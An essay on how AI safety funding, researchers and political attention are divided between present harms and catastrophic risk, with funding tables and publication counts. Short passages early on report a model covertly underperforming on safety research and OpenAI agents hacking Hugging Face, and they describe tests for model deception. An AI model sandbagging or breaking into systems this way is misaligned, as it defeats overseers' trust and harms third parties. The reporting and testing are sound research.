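# Scarce resources in AI safety: dividing money, people and political attention between present harms and catastrophic risk

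## What is scarce in AI safety, and which kinds of work compete for it

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. People in the field have long sorted this work into two agendas. One deals with present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and harm to children. The other deals with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Both need money and skilled people, and foundations, government offices and companies' safety teams have to decide how much of these each agenda gets.

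Work on present harms includes auditing hiring systems for bias. An auditor can give a system pairs of job applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and check whether the scores differ. Another project began in Florida in March 2026, when the governor directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, on AI companion apps. The partners are to produce a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm.

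Some researchers who work on catastrophic risk test whether a model deceives the people who oversee it. They might give a model a task it can do well and a reason to do it badly, then check whether it secretly underperforms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, a weekly newsletter, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. Other researchers investigate incidents, such as the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous AI behaviour, examined how those agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

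### What runs short

Money pays for all four projects and is the easiest resource to count. Researchers are harder to find, since a person who can design a good deception test has usually spent years learning how models work. Grantmakers find, check and recommend projects to funders, and without them a large fund can go unspent. Computing power matters most for experiments on large models, while a hiring audit often needs very little. Political attention is the time that lawmakers and their staff give to a subject, and a legislature is in session for a limited number of days.

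Money can buy computing power almost at once, but hiring experienced researchers takes longer. Money doesn't easily buy grantmakers either, because good ones often come from the same small group as the researchers. When Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, moved into research, the field lost a grantmaker who had led the technical AI safety programme at the funder now called Coefficient Giving (Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, 2026).

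### Opportunity cost and marginal value

The opportunity cost of a grant is the good the money would have done in its best alternative use. To estimate it, a funder needs to know the marginal value of each option, which is the good the next dollar or hour would do. This can differ a great deal from the average good done by each dollar or hour already spent.

Suppose a funder has $1 million left and scores results in points. A bias-audit group has spent $4 million and achieved 40 points, but because it started with the largest employers, its next million would add only 2. A deception-testing group has spent $1 million and achieved 6 points, and its next million would add 5. The auditors have the better average, 10 points per million compared with 6, but the next million would do more good with the testers. The opportunity cost of funding the auditors is therefore 5 points, which is 3 more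 than they would add. If another donor first gave the testers $3 million, and the million after that would add only 1 point, the auditors would become the better choice, even though neither bias nor deception had become more or less serious.

The points hide a hard moral judgement about how many wrongly rejected applicants matter as much as a small cut in the chance of extinction. The example also assumes that the last million could go to either the testers or the auditors. If the donor would never pay for a bias audit, a grant to the testers takes no money from the auditors.

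### Whether the agendas draw on the same supply

Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, often heard that worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) distracts from real problems. Krakovna's essay *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) asks whether work on immediate problems and work on longer-term ones compete for media attention, funding or talent.

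Krakovna saw almost no competition for funding. Much of the money for work on advanced AI came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), who were unlikely to fund safety work with no bearing on advanced systems. The essay describes funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Krakovna also saw little competition for talent, because the field of advanced AI safety was still tiny and attracted different people. Someone who cares most about social justice, for example, would tend to choose algorithmic bias anyway. Only media attention looked contested, but coverage of superintelligence had been so alarmist that Krakovna would have been glad to see the press drop the subject and write about today's systems.

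Some research serves both agendas, so funding it does not require choosing between them. Krakovna names work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err).

Krakovna offered no figures, and the answers describe a much smaller field than today's. The method is less dated, because an allocator can still ask where a given dollar or person would otherwise have gone, and the answer can change as organisations change. The Future of Life Institute has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it now also has the companion-app project in Florida. At least within that organisation, staff time spent on one agenda is unavailable for the other. Krakovna's list also omits computing power and grantmakers, and media attention is a poor stand-in for political attention, because a news site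 can always publish another article, while bills on chatbots and superintelligence may compete for the same committee's time.

### Where "near-term" and "long-term" came from

Many people saw the two agendas as rivals even though they overlapped so little in 2018. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traced the quarrel back to the early decades of computing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to regard talk of the far future as an embarrassment. The two outlooks came into conflict in the 2010s, when deep learning began to produce useful products and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014)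 revived the old worry. Baum used "futurists" for people who want attention to go to radically transformative future AI, and "presentists" for those who want it to go to existing and near-term AI.

Some people focused on AI's present harms called concern about long-term risks a distraction, as Kate Crawford of Microsoft did in *The New York Times* in 2016. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives.

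Many futurists, Baum argued, start from the premise that all lives count equally, including future ones, and look for whatever could change the course of civilisation. For them, transformative AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly at all with near-term AI. Crawford had written about software whose racially biased ratings of criminals led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that condemns such bias also leads futurists to rank it below the survival of future generations. Money that a donor of this sort gives to work on transformative AI would otherwise go to other catastrophic risks, which fits Krakovna's picture of separate pies.

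Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. Policies, research directions and collaborations formed around today's problems could shape what happens much later, and people working on today's problems could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, under which parties cooperate on a practical measure without settling why each of them wants it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises their view as being that the real disagreements do not sort neatly into the two camps.

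Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed in detail why they do not. They collected earlier definitions and found that the two labels mix four separate dimensions, each of them a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether the work concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects far in the future.
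- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to the very largest.

Even a single author could switch between dimensions. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

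A hiring audit sits at the near end of all four dimensions, so the label seems to fit. The Hugging Face investigation fits less well. It concerned existing agents and an event that had already happened, but it interests Cotra, who works on how people might lose control of advanced AI, because of what smarter systems could do. Prunkl and Whittlestone were more worried about the opposite combination, ordinary AI with very long-lasting effects. Current algorithms might entrench inequality beyond repair or slowly change what people expect of privacy, and a field that recognizes only two categories could overlook both risks. They placed most of their own research between those categories.

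The labels also make it easy to confuse people's reasons. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, some people work on present harms out of a duty to people alive today, others because advanced AI seems remote or unpredictable, and others because today's problems look as grave as any to come. A new forecast of when advanced AI will arrive should change the second group's priorities far more than the others'. The same confusion about reasons undermined a well-known exchange in 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon.

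### When the long term fits inside a grant

Baum remarked in passing that long-term AI "may one day become near-term AI", and several leading researchers now think that day is close. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026) reported this in October in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, adding that Hassabis's estimate earlier in 2026 was three to five years, although outlets disagree about the earlier figures.

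Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar for AGI. Legg's "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after that. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development down (Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

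A three-year grant signed in December 2026 runs until the end of 2029, and on any of these estimates the AI that "long-term" work was meant to prepare for could well arrive before then. An undated University of Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, recommended a middle ground of looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where problems are concrete enough to prepare for and not yet entrenched. Counted from today, even that window opens after Hassabis's date.

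The two dimensions that concern time are therefore much less useful for telling the agendas apart, but certainty and extremity still distinguish them. Investigators can document a biased hiring system now, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and its probability remains a matter of judgement. The terms "present harms" and "catastrophic risk" describe that difference without specifying when a catastrophe might happen. The moral argument also changes, because someone who gives priority to people alive today had a reason to set aside a danger to later generations, but has much less reason to set aside one that might arrive by 2029. However, the forecasts are about capabilities, and a catastrophe would require further steps, since a system could meet Legg's minimal standard without being able to seize power.

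Many informed people think these dates are too early. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. Even so, they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they were moving from near-term impacts to the "medium-term future".

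The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's findings on faster AI research at Anthropic to estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that the findings cover only the automation of AI research. Mastering every other field may depend on things that faster AI research does not supply, such as data from those fields. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguished claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. An allocator can accept the claims about direction and still doubt that anything decisive will happen within the period of one grant.

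The recent record is a problem for the sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, including AI researchers and the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's 18 months are too short to show whether the same correction holds over longer periods, but if it did, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

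The camps also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that a serious plan is needed at either probability. A funder who accepts Erdil's estimate should still expect about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives before a three-year grant runs out. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so on his view a research programme that needs ten years to produce results is still worth starting.

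## Counting the money

Krakovna described funding in 2018 as two separate pies but measured neither. The first step in measuring them is to decide what counts as "AI safety", since the term can cover anything from a hiring audit to research on superintelligence. The next is to list the funders and check whether each figure is a commitment (money promised, often over several years) or a disbursement (money paid out). The last is to look for dollars counted twice and estimate how wrong the total could be.

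The main table of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, most of them mainly worried about catastrophic risk. Manifund, which runs a website where donors publicly fund projects, last updated the bulletin on 1 November. Where a funder also gives to other causes, Manifund tries to count only the money for AI safety.

### Adding up the funders

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
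|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate, from $130M of grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | "Up to" $100M, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Target for money "mobilized"; over $60M by August |
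| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from a finished round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate, without published totals |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | Estimate, from €50M pledged over three to seven years |
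| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money its predecessor had left on closing |
| **Sum** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

On these figures, funding more than tripled in a year, and Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Several of the other funders are not conventional foundations. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, who pay for most of the grants it recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons organise rounds in which evaluators recommend grants and donors provide the money. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and only started making grants at scale this year.

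### Why Coefficient Giving has three totals for 2025

Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding for 2025 is given as $324 million, $351 million or $409 million, depending on the source. The public list for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund has 189 grants totaling $324 million. Manifund adds 43 grants worth $85 million from Coefficient's GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, for a total of $409 million. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient's work on those two subjects puts 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them) at $351 million.

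An outsider can't fully reconcile the three, because the public lists are incomplete and past totals get revised. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, but the lists don't include it. In the second half of September the GCR fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

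Coefficient's own figures are better for measuring growth because they count roughly the same things each year: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's table compares its own broader 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, with Coefficient's forecast for 2026. Replacing $409 million with $351 million lowers the table's 2025 total to $508 million and raises the growth to 2026 from 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold.

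Two figures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) are easy to confuse with those above. The letter reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, but this covers every cause it supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. Comparing that total with the $1 billion expected for AI in 2026 would suggest that AI funding had not grown. The letter also reports that giving by the technical AI safety team rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Comparing the $157 million, which covers only that team, with the 2026 forecast would make the growth look more than sixfold.

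Forecasts of this kind can also go badly wrong within a year. In the March letter, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because some staff would be starting organisations that could use more money later. By September it was on course to nearly triple that giving, and had committed $352 million in August alone.

### Promised and paid

The $1 billion is a total of commitments, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. These two grants add $138 million to 2026 if counted when Coefficient Giving promised the money, or about $58 million a year if spread evenly over their terms.

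The gap is wider still at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to Manifund, Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200 million. Those figures cover all its programmes, including medical research, and the foundation has not yet published a list of its AI safety grants.

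Which measure to use depends on the question. Commitments show how much funders have decided to give, and a laboratory with a signed two-year grant can start hiring before all the money arrives. Disbursements are closer to what researchers can spend this year. Manifund gives no payment schedules, so nobody can convert its $1.85 billion into disbursements, but organisations probably received much less than that in 2026.

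### Dollars that appear twice

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn is paying for the rest. Moskovitz was listed as giving about $5 million in Lightcone Commons' first round. His money therefore appears in three rows of the table. Manifund doesn't say whether Coefficient's $1 billion includes this $34 million. If he gave it separately, the rows don't overlap and their sum is correct.

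Other overlaps are clearer. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and the row for the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also includes that money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's website by the start of November, so both rows include them. BlueDot received a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025, so some of the $11 million that BlueDot hands out in 2026 may already appear in Coefficient's 2025 total.

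If all these overlaps are real, including the doubtful ones, they total about $50 million. Removing them lowers the 2026 sum by less than 3%, to $1.80 billion.

A worse mistake would be to add what recipients announce to what funders announce, because that can count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's principal supporters, so most of that $30 million could already be in the table. One can count either funders or recipients and use the other count as a check.

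### How wrong the sum could be

The forecasts affect the total much more than the overlaps do. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalising in June, Longview and Macroscopic give only as much as in 2025, and Astralis stops at the $60 million it had mobilised by August. Suppose also that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives $25 million, the figure in Manifund's own grants database, instead of $40 million. The total then falls by $385 million. Removing the overlaps as well leaves about $1.4 billion, or 2.5 times the 2025 figure.

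Even that might be generous to Astralis, which appears to use "mobilized" for money it has raised rather than money it has granted. The posting that set the $100 million target for 2026 also set a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027.

Other errors make the table's total too low. It omits many individual donors, as well as the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million in 2025, and Halcyon Futures, which starts new organisations and publishes no annual total. The table also counts Coefficient's forecast of "over" $1 billion as exactly $1 billion. On balance, $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion is a reasonable range for 2026 commitments from these funders, and the claim that funding roughly tripled is sound.

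The field was tiny by comparison a few years ago. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, later updated) cites an estimate of $9 million for 2017. For 2023, it puts AI safety grants at $46 million from Coefficient, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million from the main funds. McAleese faced the same problems on a smaller scale. Coefficient supplied much of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so McAleese left those transfers out of Coefficient's total, and multi-year grants made the annual figures fluctuate.

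McAleese counted only research aimed at risks from advanced AI and deliberately left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Manifund's boundary isn't identical, so the roughly twentyfold rise since 2023 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, any argument that relies on 2023 funding levels is out of date.

### Foundation money for present harms

There seems to be no equivalent of Manifund's bulletin for present harms, so the count has to come from foundations' own announcements. The best-known figure is the $200 million that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced in November 2023 alongside a speech by then US Vice President Kamala Harris. Their joint statement, MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, gives no time period and no breakdown by foundation. Not all of the money was new,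 since the members were "already investing" it, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*. The figure can't be converted into an annual budget, so it doesn't belong in a total for 2026.

A newer coalition's figures are easier to use. In September, Humanity AI (2026) described itself as a $500 million, five-year grantmaking initiative, which averages $100 million a year. Six of its ten founding partners had also joined the 2023 pledge. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* explains that the partners make "aligned" grants from their own budgets and also run a pooled fund. Adding a partner's aligned grants to the $500 million would therefore count them twice.

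Only a small part of the $500 million appears in public announcements so far. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the pooled fund's first awards, made in May 2026. Ten organisations, among them the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project that gives communities a say in how AI is used. Those awards total $8 million, and the other $10 million in the headline was for an open call, with applications accepted until 21 October. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists further aligned grants, with $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. Together, the announcements come to $28 million. The other partners may well have made grants that no central list records, but the $100 million a year is a plan,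 like Coefficient's forecast of a billion.

Ford's separate technology budget doesn't help much. Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* puts the budget of its Technology and Society programme at $14 million a year, but the page is undated and lists a fund for 2020–2022. The programme also covers broadband access and net neutrality. MacArthur's programme for auditing and overseeing AI is closer to the subject, but its *Technology in the Public Interest* describes what it funds without giving a budget.

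The total depends much more on scope here than it does for catastrophic risk. The McGovern Foundation spent $75.8 million on 149 grants to organisations "advancing AI for public purpose", in fields such as climate resilience and health. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits to explore how AI could help the people they serve. Including both would raise the annual figure from $100 million to about $226 million. But most of the extra money pays for putting AI to good use, and a charity that tests a chatbot for housing advice is doing different work from one that checks whether a landlord's software discriminates.

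A strict definition would push the figure below $100 million, since Humanity AI also supports the arts and education. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for community-led projects. Audits qualify, but research-only proposals do not, so a university team studying bias would need other funding.

On these figures, funders focused mainly on catastrophic risk have committed $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a year, about 14 to 19 times the $100 million a year committed to present harms. Both figures are philanthropic commitments for about the same period, but the comparison understates the money going to present harms. Humanity AI supports only US-based work, and the figure omits consumer-protection agencies, general-purpose civil rights groups and university research on fairness, all of which were dealing with discrimination and fraud long before they had to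 deal with AI. A wider count would narrow the gap, but I would not expect it to close.

None of Humanity AI's ten founding partners appears in Manifund's table, so eight years after Krakovna wrote of two pies, the two agendas still draw mostly on different foundations. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception. Its AI resilience programme covers both model safety and AI's impact on young people, so money given to one could have gone to the other.

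### Governments and companies

Government programmes often include private money. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed, and both are already in Manifund's table, so adding the full £27 million to the 2026 sum would count some of the money twice. It would raise the sum by about 2%.

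The February press release promised a second round of funding, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. It also employs over 100 technical staff, whose salaries don't appear in any list of grants.

In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness. Manifund reports awards of about $1.5 million each over one year but gives no total for the programme. The total could be negligible compared with the rest of the table, at $15 million for ten awards, or one of the larger entries, at $150 million for a hundred.

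Company safety budgets are the largest gap in the count. McAleese tried to fill it for 2023 by estimating what the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, would cost if they were nonprofits. McAleese multiplied a guess at each team's size by a typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, which McAleese thought was probably too low because companies spend far more on computing power than nonprofits do. The estimate is not a guide to current spending, because it dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees.

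Companies' contributions to outsiders are a little easier to see. NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and Mercor, which sells AI training data, promised $5 million for safety research. Manifund leaves both out of its table. NVIDIA's contribution averages $50 million a year, but it isn't cash, so a laboratory can't use it to hire anyone.

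### Comparing safety with AI development

Comparisons between spending on AI safety and the cost of building AI often match a yearly figure with one that covers many years. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 300 times McAleese's estimate of $32 million for company safety teams. But the estimate covered one year's running costs, while Microsoft was buying a stake that it hoped would pay off.

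DeepMind in the same period offers a fairer comparison because both figures cover a single company's annual spending. McAleese put its yearly expenses at about $1 billion and the cost of its safety team at $1.6 million to $15 million, or between 0.2% and 1.5% of the total. The weakest part of the estimate is the team's size, which McAleese guessed at five to 20 people.

An industry-wide comparison needs to count company safety teams as safety spending and separate the cost of developing models from the cost of running them for customers. If AI companies spent $100 billion on development in a year, they would outspend the 13 funders in Manifund's table by 54 to one. If the companies' own safety work cost $1 billion, including it would lower the ratio to 35 to one. Removing every overlap in Manifund's table would raise the original ratio only to about 55 to one.

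## Counting the researchers and the grantmakers

The fullest headcount is by McAleese, whose funding overview was the source of the 2023 figures in the last section. In September 2025 McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the field had nearly tripled in three years.

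### How McAleese counted

McAleese used an AI research tool to look for organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people each employed. If an organisation also did unrelated work, McAleese guessed what fraction of its staff worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations, including Anthropic with 40 people, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15. The other list has 45 organisations.

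Some of the guesses are too low and others too high. McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had 10 technical researchers, but someone who works there counted about 18. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was 25 people, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work dealt specifically with governing very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. Few Chinese groups appear.

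The method also misses people who do safety research at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, such as a professor who spends half the week on it. There may be many of them. In a public tracker of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences, only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable full text had identified links to known safety organisations or funders. The tracker may have missed some links, but much of the growth in published safety research clearly comes from outside the organisations that specialise in it.

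The 1,100 figure covers more than work on catastrophic risk. McAleese's second list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, and both are better known for work on present harms. Nobody seems to have made a similar headcount for present harms alone.

No one seems to have published a full count for 2026. Some of McAleese's entries are out of date. For example, the list gives the UK AI Security Institute 50 technical staff, but it now has over 100. Extrapolating from the field's average growth since 2022, about 40% a year, gives about 1,500 people by the autumn of 2026.

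### What share of AI research concerns safety

A widely quoted figure is that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper cites two sources from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for the figure, rather than a count of its own.

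One of these was *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which covered interpretability, robustness (whether a system still works in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and reward learning (how a system can learn what people want). Acharya was also one of Bengio's co-authors.

The other source was an online almanac from the center's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which trained a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from a very large collection of research. *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022. The next update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

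ETO wrote its own, very broad definition of AI safety because the field has no accepted one. The articles it found include work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so the 2% covers a good deal of research on present harms, and the share devoted to catastrophic risk must have been smaller. Anyone who quotes 1–3% to show how few researchers work on catastrophic risk is, if anything, overstating their number.

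The figure is also old. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 main papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or something else. A second model then reread the papers marked as safety or ethics and removed those where the subject was only a side issue. By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%.

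Silva used a narrow definition of safety, limited to highly capable systems and the risks of misalignment, misuse and loss of control. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI-related addiction and loss of skills, used a broader definition and found that safety made up about 12% of papers at top AI conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. The tracker of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS gives a share of 8.3% for 2026 so far.

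These counts aren't directly comparable with ETO's 2%, which covers all AI research, not only the most selective conferences. A better comparison is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which put safety at about 2% of papers at top machine learning venues. Definitions differ there too, but the newer counts are all several times higher.

Much of this research is only indirectly connected to catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or ways to control a model that may be working against its overseers. That count probably understates the effort, because many safety researchers publish in company reports, preprints and blog posts, and some study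 interpretability in the hope of catching a deceptive model.

### Two groups of authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether safety researchers and ethics researchers work together. They used "ethics" to mean research on fairness, accountability and other present harms. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that belonged to neither field.

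This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller called a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed if it had keywords from both. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. The safety and ethics totals are close partly because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva, who did not, found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same years.

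They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors from the same camp. This share measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It would be about 50% if the two camps were about equal in size and authors chose co-authors without regard to camp.

However, the 83.1% appears to leave out the 2,328 authors, just over half of the network, who had published on both sides and so counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within their own camp. These percentages match the 83.1% exactly if all links to mixed authors are ignored. For every 100 links between safety authors, there would then be about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the camps, so 177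 of 213 links, or 83.1%, would be within a camp.

The headline figure shows that safety specialists rarely co-author papers with ethics specialists, but it doesn't describe the typical author in the network. The mixed group is also a little inflated, since a single safety paper that mentions fairness could put its author there.

The abstract also reports that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but in the results the 5% refers to authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety author to each ethics author, and the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, controlled 88.1% of those chains. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people who would be hard to replace.

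Their own check weakens that conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still controlled 86.4% of the chains, so a few prolific authors connect the network however it is divided. Another of their tests gives better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

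These results give some support to Krakovna's view that the two agendas attract different people. The research also requires different skills. In Silva's count, 38% of safety papers analysed the inside of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers, while ethics researchers were about ten times as likely to study people. A deception-testing group would probably not hire an expert in auditing hiring systems, even if that expert were available.

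But co-authorship can't show whether the agendas compete for people, because competition depends on what those people would have done instead. Suppose every new doctoral student in machine learning had to choose between a fairness group and an interpretability group. The groups would be competing for every student, but if the students stayed where they started, the co-authorship network would show two separate clusters. Detecting the competition would require studying the students' choices, for example by asking which offers they had turned down.

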